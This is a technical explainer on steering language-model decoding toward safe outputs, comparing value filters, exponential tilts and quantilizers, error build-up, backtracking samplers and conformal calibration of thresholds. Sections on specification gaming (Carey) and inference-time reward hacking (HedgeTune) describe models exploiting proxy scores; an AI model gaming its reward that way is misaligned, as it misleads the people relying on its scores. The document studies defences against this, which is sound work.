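If the value estimates lie between 0 and 1, tilting makes no token more than e^λ times as likely as it was under the base policy, because the weight exp(λV̂(a)) is at most e^λ and its average over the base policy is at least 1. This limit is about 2.7 at λ = 1, 20 at λ = 3 and 22,000 at λ = 10. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives its general form for any bounded reward.

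The actual increase is often much smaller. It is a factor of at most exp(λ · (the token's estimate − the average estimate)), so a tilt at λ = 10 changes little when every candidate has nearly the same estimate. In the four-token example, A's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.905, a factor of 2.3. The increase approaches e^λ only if the tokens with nearly all the base probability have estimates close to 0 and a rare token has an estimate close to 1.

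Still, for a given KL divergence, a filter minimizes the largest factor by which any token's probability increases. The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(a)/π(a)) over the tokens the policy picks, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. A policy with a divergence of 1.02 nats must therefore make some token at least e^1.02 ≈ 2.8 times as likely. The filter achieves this minimum because it multiplies the probability of every accepted token by the same factor.

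The uniform case with exact estimates shows how the choice of what to hold equal decides which rule looks better:

| Rule | Average value | KL | Largest increase in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, c = 0.65 | 0.827 | 1.02 | 2.8 times |
| Tilt, same threshold (λ = 1.83) | 0.650 | 0.13 | 2.2 times |
| Tilt, same KL (λ = 7.4) | 0.875 | 1.02 | 7.0 times |
| Tilt, same largest increase (λ = 2.6) | 0.703 | 0.25 | 2.8 times |

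The filter's advantage over the tilt in the last row is general. If no token may become more than K times as likely, the highest average estimate comes from giving the best-scored tokens K times their base probability until the total reaches one, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/K. The quantilizer is therefore the best rule for a developer who wants to limit how much hidden harm can grow, while the tilt is best for limiting KL divergence.

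### A fixed threshold does not fix the limit

The guarantee weakens as the accepted probability mass shrinks, and a fixed threshold does not control that mass. At c = 0.5, the filter might accept 99% of the probability at one step and 1% at the next, where a hidden harm could grow a hundredfold. If only one token passes and its base probability is 0.0001, the filter makes it 10,000 times as likely. A tilt at λ = 10 would make the same token only about 150 times as likely if its estimate were 1 and all the others were 0.5.

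A quantilizer fixes q and computes the threshold from it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the threshold as the lowest score exceeded by at most a fraction q of the base distribution. Options that score exactly at the threshold share the part of q that higher-scoring options leave unused. With q = 0.5 in the four-token example, A gets 0.4 of the available 0.5 and B gets the remaining 0.1, so their final probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At this q, no estimation error can make any token more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution.

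The drawback is that a quantilizer removes the same share of probability whether or not any candidate is unsafe. With q = 0.5, it discards half the probability even if every candidate has a value of 0.99, while a filter would remove nothing. If every candidate in the top half is unsafe, the quantilizer still picks one of them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limits of this kind for AI agents in general and expects them to reduce performance significantly because they restrict the agent uniformly.

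*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) instead gives its quantilising agent a fixed reward threshold, like the value filter's. It leaves open how the agent could adapt the threshold as it learns.

The number of candidates sampled also limits how much either rule can raise a token's probability. In the experiments of Einbinder and colleagues, the filter and the tilt both pick each token from at most 40 samples of the base policy. A token can be picked only if it is among those samples, and the chance of that is at most 40 times its base probability. Neither rule can therefore raise a token's probability by more than a factor of 40. This limit applies to the tilt at λ = 10, whose theoretical factor is 22,000, and to a filter with a tiny accepted mass, even when it falls back on the highest estimate.

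### Hidden benefits

The cost argument assumes that whatever the estimator misses can only do harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the argument can fail when the missed effects can also be good. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the estimator misses a benefit of 1 from the first and a harm of 1 from the second. The base policy's average hidden effect is zero, but a filter that accepts only the second token has an average hidden effect of −1. Multiplying the base policy's average by 1/Z_c still gives zero, so it doesn't predict this harm.

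Carey proves that quantilizers have the best guarantee when hidden benefits have an upper limit. If only hidden harms have a limit, either copying the base distribution or always picking the top-scored action has a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. When harm is measured as the chance of an unsafe ending, it lies between 0 and 1, so the limit for the filter applies to it. Helpfulness is different, because a filter can delete the only token that leads to a useful answer.

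The tilt partly protects tokens with hidden benefits. Kang's limit works in both directions, so no token's probability falls by more than a factor of e^λ. Every token keeps at least 37% of its base probability at λ = 1, but the guarantee drops to 0.005% at λ = 10, which is little better than deletion.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated control tasks where the score differed from the true goal. In one, a car had to leave a valley quickly but was scored for being far to the right. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the score. Compared with agents that imitated all the demonstrations, they did substantially better in one task, though only with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the conditions of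 the guarantee. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule, so a limit proven for the rule may not hold for a learned version.

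## How do small errors build up over a whole response?

A decoder applies its rule hundreds of times in one response, so an error that hardly matters at one token can still change the whole response. Rohatgi and colleagues study this with two examples that can be calculated by hand. In both, the estimate is off by at most a modest factor, yet the output distribution ends up far from the intended one.

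### A small bias repeated at every token

In their first example, a response has H tokens, each of which is a, b or c. The base policy picks each letter with probability 1/3. A response is safe if it contains no c. A text without a c therefore has value (2/3)^k when k tokens remain, and a text with a c has value 0.

The goal is to sample from the base model restricted to safe responses, which here picks a and b with equal probability at every position. A decoder that multiplies each base probability by the exact value, as FUDGE does, achieves this goal exactly.

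Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a, and exact otherwise. The letter c still gets a weight of zero, so every response is safe. But the decoder picks the letter a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

Over H tokens, this bias adds about εH/4 to the expected number of a's. That number also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √H/2. The bias is therefore about ε√H/2 standard deviations, and it becomes easier to see as the response gets longer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the TV from the goal is at least a constant times ε√H, until it levels off near 1. The values for this example are:

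| Tokens | TV, ε = 0.01 | TV, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A larger bias makes many safe responses far too rare. If the estimate for a is twice the true value and H is 100, every response with at most 50 a's is at least 360 times rarer than it should be. These responses make up more than half of the goal distribution.

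### The same bias in an exponent

The exponential tilt turns a value error of η into a factor of e^(λη) on the token's weight. A factor of 1 + ε therefore corresponds to a value error of

η = ln(1 + ε)/λ

For a factor of 1.1, that is an error of 0.095 at λ = 1, but only 0.0095 at λ = 10.

To see the effect on length, take a text made only of a's and b's that are equally safe, and suppose the estimate for a is always 0.01 too high. The table shows how long the response must be before the TV reaches 0.5:

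| Tilt strength | Factor on the weight of a | Tokens until TV = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1.010 | about 73,000 |
| λ = 3 | 1.030 | about 8,100 |
| λ = 10 | 1.105 | about 730 |

Making the tilt ten times stronger reduces the length by a factor of 100. In this sense, exponentiation amplifies a repeated error by an amount that depends on the strength λ.

The tilt cannot do worse than this square-root growth. At each token, the KL divergence between the exact and the mistaken tilt is at most λ²η²/2 nats. Divergences add up over a response, so the total is at most Hλ²η²/2. The TV is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence, which gives

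TV over H tokens ≤ λη√H/2

This limit is useful when the errors are small. For η = 0.15, it reaches 1 and is no longer informative after 178 tokens at λ = 1, and after two tokens at λ = 10.

The value filter has no comparable limit. If an error pushes b just below the threshold at every step, the filter never outputs b. The share of the goal distribution it can still produce then halves with each token, so the TV reaches 0.999 after ten tokens.

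### An estimate that lags by one token

In the second example of Rohatgi and colleagues, the tokens are 0 and 1, and the base policy picks each half the time. The reward is the fraction of ones. They set the tilt strength equal to the response length H, so the whole-response optimum picks 1 with probability 0.731 at every position.

The estimator in this example gives each text the weight that was correct one token earlier, which is always within a factor of two of the current correct weight. But the two candidates for the next token follow the same text, so they get the same estimate. The weights cancel, and the decoder reproduces the base policy. The output diverges from the optimum by 0.12 nats per token, or 12 nats over 100 tokens.

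A filter with a lagging estimate fails in the same way, because it accepts either all the candidates or none. A bad token affects the estimate only when the next token is being chosen, and it then lowers the estimate equally for every candidate. A fallback that picks the candidate with the highest estimate therefore cannot distinguish between them.

The late estimate still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, but a decoder that only moves forward cannot use that information.

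### The filter in the three-letter example

With a threshold just above zero, the filter accepts *a* and *b*, rejects *c* and reproduces the goal exactly. Overrating *a* has no effect, however large ε is and however long the response, because no estimate crosses the threshold.

However, the threshold must not exceed (2/3)^(H−1), the value after a safe first letter. For 100 tokens this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which no trained network could distinguish from zero.

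A threshold of 0.5 rejects every candidate until the last two positions, because the value is 2/3 with one token left but 4/9 with two left. The accepted mass is therefore zero from the start, which violates the assumption behind the filter's guarantees.

In the implementation of Einbinder and colleagues, the fallback would choose each of the first 98 tokens by taking the candidate with the highest estimate among 40 samples. If the estimates are exact, a and b tie, and taking whichever the sampler drew first is a fair choice, so the output is still correct. But any overestimate of a, even by one part in a million, breaks every tie in favor of a. The response then begins with 98 a's, and the TV is practically 1. The FUDGE rule with ε = 0.1 has a TV of only 0.19 at this length.

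The problem comes from the fallback, which behaves like an infinitely strong tilt. How often it is used depends on how likely the base model is to succeed. In the safety tests of Einbinder and colleagues, 76% to 86% of the base model's responses were harmless, so a typical prompt starts with a chance of success well above 0.5, though a prompt that usually leads to an unsafe response may not.

### Masks that only ask whether success is still possible

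A filter with a threshold just above zero is a mask that allows any token after which a correct response is still possible. Developers use such masks to make language models write valid code or follow a grammar, a technique called locally constrained decoding.

The mask is exact in the three-letter example only because a and b have the same value. In general, the goal gives each token a probability proportional to its base probability times its value. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the base model would finish correctly 90% of the time after one and 1% of the time after the other. The better token should then be 90 times as likely as the other, but the mask allows both and leaves them equally likely. Half of the responses therefore start with the worse token, and the mask then has to rule out almost every continuation the base model would write.

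Rohatgi and colleagues show the result by asking a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Without a mask, only 6 of 10,000 32-token responses met the conditions. With the mask, one story was about a party and "two hamburgars". The mask allowed the start of the word, and by the time it blocked the usual ending, only a misspelling was possible.

At every step, the filter divides by the accepted mass, Z_c, which multiplies the response's base probability by 1/Z_c. This makes responses too common if they pass through steps where the filter accepts little probability mass.

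A higher threshold reduces the distortion among the tokens that pass. Their values all lie between c and 1, so the odds between any two differ from the goal's odds by at most a factor of 1/c, which is 2 at c = 0.5. But the filter also removes tokens below c that have some probability under the goal, such as C in the four-token example (12%).

### When a filtered response can still be unsafe

These distortions change which safe responses appear, but a separate guarantee covers how likely a response is to be safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the filter's values are exact and some token always passes, continuing with the filter from any text it can reach is at least as safe as continuing with the base policy. The chance of a safe ending is therefore at least c.

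The proof works backwards from the end of the response, where the two policies have the same reward. One token earlier, the filter removes only candidates with values below c. The value of the text so far is the average of its candidates' values and is at least c, so removing those candidates can only raise the average. The same argument applies at each earlier token.

With a 0/1 reward, an exact filter produces only safe responses, so every unsafe response from a real filter has an identifiable cause.

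An unsafe last token has a true value of 0, so it passes the threshold c only if its estimate is at least c too high. If the errors in the last-token estimates are smaller than c and some candidate passes at every step, every response is safe, however wrong the earlier estimates were. Errors in the middle of a response can make the text awkward, but they do not add up to an unsafe ending by themselves.

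Small errors can build up when no candidate passes the threshold and the decoder falls back on the one with the highest estimate. Its true value can be up to 2η below that of the best candidate, if its estimate is η too high and the best candidate's is η too low. The loss can repeat at the next step. With η = 0.05, a text with a value of 0.45 could in the worst case reach a point with no safe ending after five such steps.

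Sampling only a limited number of candidates makes the fallback more common. If the text so far has value V, the accepted tokens have a total probability of at least (V − c)/(1 − c), because their values are at most 1 and the rejected tokens' values are below c. For V = 0.55 and c = 0.5, that is at least 10%, so the chance that all 40 sampled candidates are rejected is at most 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. If V equals c, the lower bound is zero, and the accepted tokens' total probability can be tiny.

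Before Einbinder and colleagues added any noise to the value estimates, a language model judged 6.5% to 7.5% of the filtered responses on their three datasets to be unsafe. Some of those judgments may be wrong. The remaining unsafe responses must come from large errors in the estimates, limited sampling or the fallback, including its use on prompts where no first token passes.

### Why the tilt can miss a rare success

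The exponential tilt has no such guarantee, even with exact values. At the last token, it multiplies the odds of a safe ending by e^λ. If the base policy would end unsafely 10% of the time at that point, the tilt reduces this to 3.9% at λ = 1 and to about 5 in a million at λ = 10.

A strong tilt is therefore nearly as good as a filter at the last token, but the text may already be unsafe by then. In the three-letter example with ten tokens, a safe first letter has a value of 0.026 and an unsafe one has a value of 0. The tilt depends on the difference between these values, not their ratio, so at λ = 10 it multiplies the odds of choosing the safe letter over the unsafe one by only 1.3, even though an unsafe first letter makes a safe response impossible.

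| Rule, exact values, ten tokens | Chance of a safe response |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 1.7% |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 10 | 28% |
| Whole-response optimum, λ = 10 | 99.7% |
| Filter, threshold just above zero | 100% |

With 100 tokens, the tilt at λ = 10 makes a safe response about 19 times as likely as under the base policy, but its probability is still below 10⁻¹⁶. Using the soft value in the exponent instead of the ordinary value avoids this shortfall.

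### Errors that contradict each other

Whether errors accumulate depends less on their size than on whether the estimates at successive tokens agree. Since the value of a text is the average of its candidates' values, exact estimates satisfy

V(text so far) = Σ π(a) · V(a)

This is the Bellman equation, and the Bellman error is how far an estimator is from satisfying it. A developer can measure this error at any step without knowing the true values.

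An estimator can be wrong and still satisfy the equation. Suppose that, at every step, the three-letter estimator overrates texts that begin with an a by 10%, instead of overrating texts that end in an a. The first letter is then an a with probability 0.524. After that, all the candidates share the same factor, which cancels, so the TV stays at 0.024 however long the response is.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this in general. If the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation, they are the exact values for some other reward, and the decoder samples correctly for that reward. The TV from the goal then has a bound that depends on the largest error factor but not on the length. Estimates computed from the ratio between a retrained model's probabilities and the base model's satisfy the equation by construction, while a network trained separately on text prefixes is not guaranteed to. Rohatgi and colleagues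 suggest that this difference explains why such implicit estimates seem to work better for token-level steering.

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) bound the error that builds up when value estimates at neighbouring positions are inconsistent. They prove that if the two sides of the Bellman equation always agree to within a factor of 1 + δ, multiplying by the estimate token by token gives a distribution within a total variation distance of 2Hδ of the target, where H is the response length in tokens. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if δ is below 1/(2H). For a response of 500 tokens, the estimates at neighbouring positions would have to agree to within 0.1%.

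Zhu and Lu conclude that above this level the guidance becomes too weak to help much. That does not follow from their theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the error. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, the Bellman error is 5%, so the bound reaches 1 at ten tokens. The actual TV is 0.06 at ten tokens and 0.19 at 100.

They also prove a limit on every method that works by sampling from the base policy and querying the estimate. In the worst case, the time these methods need to come within a TV of 1/3 of the target grows at least in proportion to (1 + δ)^(2H/3). For 300 tokens, this is about 17,000 if δ is 5% and about 2 if δ is 1/300. It is so large at 5% because a 5% disagreement at each step can make the estimate drift from the true value by a factor of 1.05^300 over the response. If δ is 1/H, the total drift stays below a factor of e.

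### Backtracking

If the estimator's total error stays within a fixed factor at every position, a decoder can avoid the build-up of errors by deleting tokens as well as adding them. Rohatgi and colleagues do this with VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking). It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to counting problems.

At each step, VGB chooses between adding a token and deleting the latest one:

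- the weight for adding token a is π(a) · V̂(a), as in FUDGE;
- the weight for deleting the latest token is V̂ of the current text.

It picks one of these moves with probability proportional to the move's weight. In the version they analyse, it also stays where it is half the time.

In the lagging example, the total weight for adding a token depends on whether the latest token was good. VGB therefore deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41, not counting pauses. This lets it correct mistakes using the late information that a forward-only decoder wastes.

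The walk reaches the right distribution because its moves between neighbouring texts balance. Multiplying each weight by the base probability of the text VGB is moving from makes the weight for adding a token equal to the weight for deleting it. In such a walk, the long-run share of time at each text is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A complete response has only one connection, to the text one token shorter, and that connection's weight is the response's base probability times its final score. If that score is the true reward, complete responses appear in the right proportions even though the estimates along the way are wrong.

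A forward-only decoder writes a response of length H in H steps, but a decoder that can also delete text takes longer. With exact values, it is equally likely to add or delete, so the text grows and shrinks at random and takes about H² steps to reach full length reliably. The proven running time is of order H³, and a known modification reduces it to order H².

The guarantee also requires estimates within a fixed factor of the truth, and a small absolute error is not enough. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a task where only one string of H zeros and ones is correct. An estimator that returns 0 throughout the first half of every response is never off by more than 2^(−H/2), which is less than one in a million for H = 40. But the decoder cannot use those zeros to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, so the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with H. A small η therefore does not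 guarantee a good response when success is rare, whichever rule uses the estimate.

### Experiments with backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained estimators. To save time, they stopped each run at the first complete response, although this can bias the output. In the three-letter task, with 5 to 10 tokens, VGB stayed closer to the goal than the forward-only decoder, and its advantage grew with length.

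A second task made some positions harder to judge than others. The bits came in blocks of four or five, and the last bit of each block showed whether the sum of the earlier ones was odd or even. Every block had to end in 0. The estimator soon learned to recognise a bad ending, but took much longer to predict it one bit earlier. Until it could, a forward-only decoder would get each block wrong half the time, so it would complete ten blocks correctly about once in a thousand attempts. VGB deletes the bad ending and tries again. It found correct responses in less time, even counting the extra steps.

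They also trained a small language model on strings of balanced brackets and gave it an unusual opening that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. Each method generated 3,000 completions:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Forward-only, weight V̂ | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Highest estimate of 8 candidates per token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
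| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Always taking the highest estimate gave the most correct completions but little variety. VGB kept the variety but took 23 times as many steps as the forward-only decoder. The momentum version of VGB makes the walk less likely to reverse direction and needs far fewer steps. But in another test on 12 openings, the momentum version matched the correct distribution no better than the forward-only decoder did, while VGB matched it better on all 12.

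That test also compared VGB with the simplest alternative, generating complete responses until one is correct. VGB used fewer steps on 10 of the 12 openings, but the difference was often small. On the hardest opening, it needed 440 steps instead of 981. Backtracking should help more with longer responses, where starting over almost never produces a correct one.

For the story without an "e", VGB used only the mask and a fixed guess at how often the base model breaks the rule, with no trained estimator. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's stories more coherent than those written with the mask alone.

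### Parallel drafts and corrected drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo extends many drafts at once instead of going back. After each token, it computes the ratio of the new value estimate to the previous one for every draft. It then draws a new set of drafts in proportion to these ratios, so it tends to copy drafts with high ratios and drop those with low ones. At the end it returns one draft at random. If an early error favoured a draft, other drafts can still replace it later.

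Zhu and Lu prove that the method comes within a TV of τ of the target if the number of drafts is at least

L⁶ · H · (1 + δ)^(6(H−1)) / (2τ)

where L is the largest factor by which the estimate can change from one token to the next. For L = 2, H = 100 and τ = 0.1, this is 32,000 drafts if the estimates are perfectly consistent and about 12 million if δ is 1%. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer drafts may do. There is no guarantee at all if one token can reduce the estimate to zero, as c does in the three-letter example.

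The Metropolis–Hastings correction works on complete responses. The decoder writes a response token by token and records how much its rule over- or under-produces that response relative to the target. It then writes another response and decides at random whether to switch to it, with a lower probability if the rule over-produces the new response more than the current one. In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, a response with 60 a's is 2.6 times as over-produced as one with 50, so the decoder accepts a switch from 50 a's to 60 only 39% of the time. Repeating this over many rounds removes the bias.

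According to Zhu and Lu, the time for this correction grows roughly with L · H³ when δ is of order 1/H, the same rate as for VGB. Their version does not require L in advance, whereas VGB does when each step adds a whole sentence. The time for sequential Monte Carlo grows more slowly with H, as H², but it also grows with L⁶ and 1/τ. Halving the permitted TV therefore doubles the number of drafts, while the Metropolis–Hastings correction needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for the same improvement.

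All three methods rely on the score of the finished response. If that score is the true reward, they can come as close to the target as the developer's compute budget allows. If the score comes from a learned model, they converge to the distribution defined by that model's scores, including any unsafe responses wrongly scored as safe.

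## How should the threshold and the tilt strength be set?

A developer can use data to set the threshold so that the filter changes at most a chosen share of the responses that would have ended safely, even if the value estimates are poor. The tilt strength has no comparable guarantee. Most methods for choosing it either ignore errors in the estimates or can adjust the strength in the wrong direction because of them. Tuning the strength against trusted scores avoids both problems, but the developer needs such scores.

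### A limit on unnecessary interventions

An unnecessary intervention is a change to a response that the base policy would have finished safely. The value filter makes one when a response's value dips below c at some token even though the response would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens when the values are exact. If the base policy answers a prompt safely with probability p, then

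share of safe responses whose value ever falls below c ≤ [(1 − p)/p] / [(1 − c)/c]

The numerator is the odds of an unsafe ending at the start, and the denominator is the same odds at the threshold. For a prompt with p = 0.9, the starting odds are 1 to 9. At c = 0.1 the odds at the threshold are 9 to 1, so the filter affects at most 1/81 of the safe responses, or 1.2%. The limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 44% at c = 0.8. At c = 0.9 it is 100%, which gives no guarantee.

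The proof follows the odds of an unsafe ending through the responses that end safely. Let V be the value of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the next token in a safe response is a with probability π(a)V(a)/V. The average of the new odds is therefore

Σ [π(a)V(a)/V] · [(1 − V(a))/V(a)] = Σ π(a)(1 − V(a))/V = (1 − V)/V

which is the odds before the token. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is a martingale. In the four-token example, the odds start at 0.34/0.66 = 0.515. They become 0.11 after A, 0.43 after B, 1.5 after C and 9 after D. Safe responses choose these tokens with probabilities 0.545, 0.318, 0.121 and 0.015, so the average is again 0.515.

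Ville's inequality (1939) then limits how often the odds can climb. For any martingale that is never negative, the chance of ever reaching k times the starting value is at most 1/k. If we stop following each response once its odds reach k times the starting value, the average odds still equal the starting value. The stopped responses alone contribute at least k times the starting value multiplied by their share, so their share cannot exceed 1/k. A value below c means that the odds have climbed from (1 − p)/p to more than (1 − c)/c, and the chance of this is at most the first number divided by the second.

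Some prompts reach the limit exactly. Suppose 80% of the base probability goes to first tokens that always lead to a safe ending, and 20% goes to first tokens with a value of 0.5. Then p is 0.9. A threshold just above 0.5 removes the second group, and with it 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of the safe responses.

For a whole set of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average (1 − p)/p over the prompts that produced the safe responses. Prompts with a high p count more in this average because they produce more safe responses, and the result simplifies to (1 − P)/P, where P is the overall share of safe responses. In their tests P ranged from 0.76 to 0.86, so at c = 0.5 the limit would be between 16% and 32%.

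### Why an estimated value breaks the limit

The odds computed from a learned estimate may not stay constant on average. For example, if every estimate is 0.2 too low, a threshold of 0.5 acts like a threshold of 0.7, and the limit for a prompt with p = 0.9 rises from 11% to 26%.

Scattered errors can do more damage, because a single low estimate is enough to trigger the filter and a long response includes many estimates. Suppose the true value stays at 0.9 for 200 tokens and each estimate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each estimate has a 0.4% chance of falling below 0.5, but 54% of such responses contain at least one estimate that low.

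The same difficulty arises in *E-valuator* (2025), which applies Ville's inequality to the scores of verifiers that check AI agents' work. The paper states the resulting error limit for a perfectly estimated ratio of probabilities.

### Calibrating the threshold on safe responses

Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit by measuring how low the estimates actually go on safe text. The developer first picks α, the largest share of safe responses that the filter may change, and then:

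1. samples responses to held-out prompts from the base policy and keeps the n responses that the judge labels safe;
2. records the lowest value estimate at any token of each response;
3. sorts these n minimums and sets c to the k-th lowest, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 99 safe responses and α = 0.05, k is 5. The minimum of a new safe response is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 minimums. It lies below the fifth lowest of the other 99 only if it is among the five lowest of all 100, which happens 5% of the time.

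*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this method to any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Here the loss is 1 if the filter would change a safe response and 0 otherwise, and raising c can never lower it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property, the actual loss can exceed the target by almost any amount. A developer therefore cannot directly use the method to guarantee the safety of a tilt, because with imperfect value estimates the true safety rate may rise and then fall as λ grows.

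Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 held-out examples per dataset, of which 79% to 86% were safe. The measured rate of interventions on safe responses closely tracked α on all three datasets. At α = 0.05, the filter left 81% to 85% of all responses unchanged. Calibration takes little compute because one pass over each response gives its minimum score, and therefore its loss at every threshold.

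Calibration depends only on the order of the minimums, so it cancels any consistent shift. If every estimate is 0.2 too low, the threshold c is also 0.2 lower and the filter accepts exactly the same tokens. Calibration does not cancel noise, however, and in the example with a true value of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold for α = 0.05 would be about 0.38. A noisy estimator therefore needs a lower threshold to keep the target intervention rate, which lets more unsafe tokens through.

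### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any estimator, even a useless one. If the estimates were random numbers, the calibrated filter would still change only a share α of the safe responses, but it would change about the same share of the unsafe ones. The guarantee limits false alarms. It does not cover how many unsafe responses the filter catches or what it replaces them with. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge that labelled the calibration responses.

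The limit is an average over prompts. An intervention rate of 5% could mean that the filter never intervenes on 90% of prompts and changes half of the safe responses to the other 10%. Innocent questions about medicines or weapons could easily be in that 10%.

It is also an average over possible calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states for the general method. With 860 safe responses and α = 0.05, the long-run rate for a single threshold would usually be between 3.5% and 6.5%.

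Finally, the calibration responses and the new ones must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) refines the method but keeps this assumption and holds the trained model fixed, so a developer should not calibrate on the responses that trained the estimator. A new user population, a different sampling temperature or an updated base model can also break the guarantee. The steering itself cannot cause drift that breaks it, because whether the filter intervenes at all depends only on text that the base policy wrote.

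### Ways to choose the tilt strength

The tilt changes the probabilities wherever the candidates' estimates differ, so it has no obvious equivalent of a response that the filter leaves alone. Developers instead choose λ in one of four ways, which respond differently to errors:

| Way of choosing λ | Every estimate too high by the same amount | Random noise in the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed value | No change | No change |
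| Solved at each step from V̂ | λ_t falls, possibly to zero | λ_t tends to fall |
| KL budget | No change | λ falls |
| Tuned against trusted scores | No change | λ falls if high scores stop indicating good responses |

A fixed λ is the simplest choice, and it limits how much the text can change. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded by B, the KL divergence over T tokens is at most λTB, however wrong the estimates are. For 200 tokens and values between 0 and 1, the bound is 200 nats at λ = 1, which allows almost any change to the response.

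### A strength solved from the estimates

Because the constrained tilt adjusts λ_t to bring the average estimate up to c, it steers more strongly when the estimates are too low and less when they are too high. In the four-token example at c = 0.8, underestimating A by 0.08 raises λ_t from 3.04 to about 11.7. If the underestimate is 0.1 or more, no finite λ_t reaches the target. At c = 0.7, overestimating every token by 0.05 lifts the average estimate from 0.66 to 0.71, so λ_t falls to zero even though the true average is below the target.

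Random noise also weakens this rule, because overestimated tokens make the target easier to reach. In Einbinder and colleagues' simulation with a base policy concentrated around 0.4, random errors of up to 0.10 lowered λ_t from 9.01 to 7.61. The average estimate still met the target of 0.55, but the average true value would be only about 0.53.

Other methods solve for the strength less often than at every token. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) applies the same rule to image generation, using for each prompt the smallest strength that reaches a target average reward. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which places thresholds on several rewards at once, treats an exact solution during decoding as requiring too much computation. With a single threshold and 40 scored candidates, finding the exact solution takes only a one-dimensional search.

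*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* moves the search offline. It scores a response by a learned helpfulness reward minus a multiple of a learned harm score, and uses a small calibration set of prompts to choose one multiple for all later use. A binary search works because the expected harm score never rises as the multiple increases. The result solves the constrained problem exactly for whole responses, but is only a heuristic for token-level decoding. Because the search relies on the harm model's scores, the multiple can be too small if that model misses some harms. The paper warns that the chosen multiple may be sensitive to a change in the prompts, and suggests repeating the search on resampled calibration sets and using one of the higher multiples.

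### A KL budget

Another option is to fix how far the steered policy may move from the base policy. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) sets such a limit for whole responses and treats the tilt strength as the multiplier that enforces it. For a single token, *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives an approximation for small budgets. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores under the base policy and δ is the budget in nats, then

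δ ≈ λ²σ²/2, so λ ≈ √(2δ)/σ

In the four-token example σ is 0.26, so a budget of 0.05 nats gives a strength of about 1.2 by this formula and 1.36 by exact calculation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would raise the typical σ to about 0.31 and lower the strength given by the formula to 1.0.

The budget also limits how far errors in the value estimate can move the policy. The policy that uses the exact values and the one that uses the estimated values both stay within a total variation distance of √(δ/2) of the base policy, so they are at most √(2δ) apart, or 0.32 here, whatever the errors are.

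A fixed budget works poorly when the candidates are nearly tied. If their estimates have a spread of only 0.02, the same budget allows a strength of about 16. If the true values are equal, that spread is all error, and a rule that always uses its full budget shifts the model's probabilities in response to error alone. A developer can avoid this by also capping the strength, λ.

### Tuning against trusted scores

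The remaining approach measures whether steering helps. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Hadi Khalaf and colleagues introduce HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses that each have an easily computed steering score, used to guide the model, and a trusted score from a stronger judge or a larger reward model. For an exponential tilt, the slope of the average trusted score as λ increases equals the covariance of the two scores under the steered policy. HedgeTune looks for the λ at which this covariance reaches zero. Beyond that point, responses with higher steering scores are no longer better on average.

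The four-token example shows such a peak. Suppose the estimates for A to D are 0.75, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.25, so that B wrongly scores above A. The average true value rises from 0.66 at λ = 0 to 0.76 at λ ≈ 7.7. It then falls to 0.73 at λ = 20 and approaches 0.70 as λ grows further and the probability of B approaches 1.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the average trusted score has at most one turning point as the tilt strength changes, which would make the best strength easy to find. This is true if quality first rises and then falls with the proxy score. A more irregular relationship can produce several turning points, so comparing a range of strengths is safer than relying on a single turning point.

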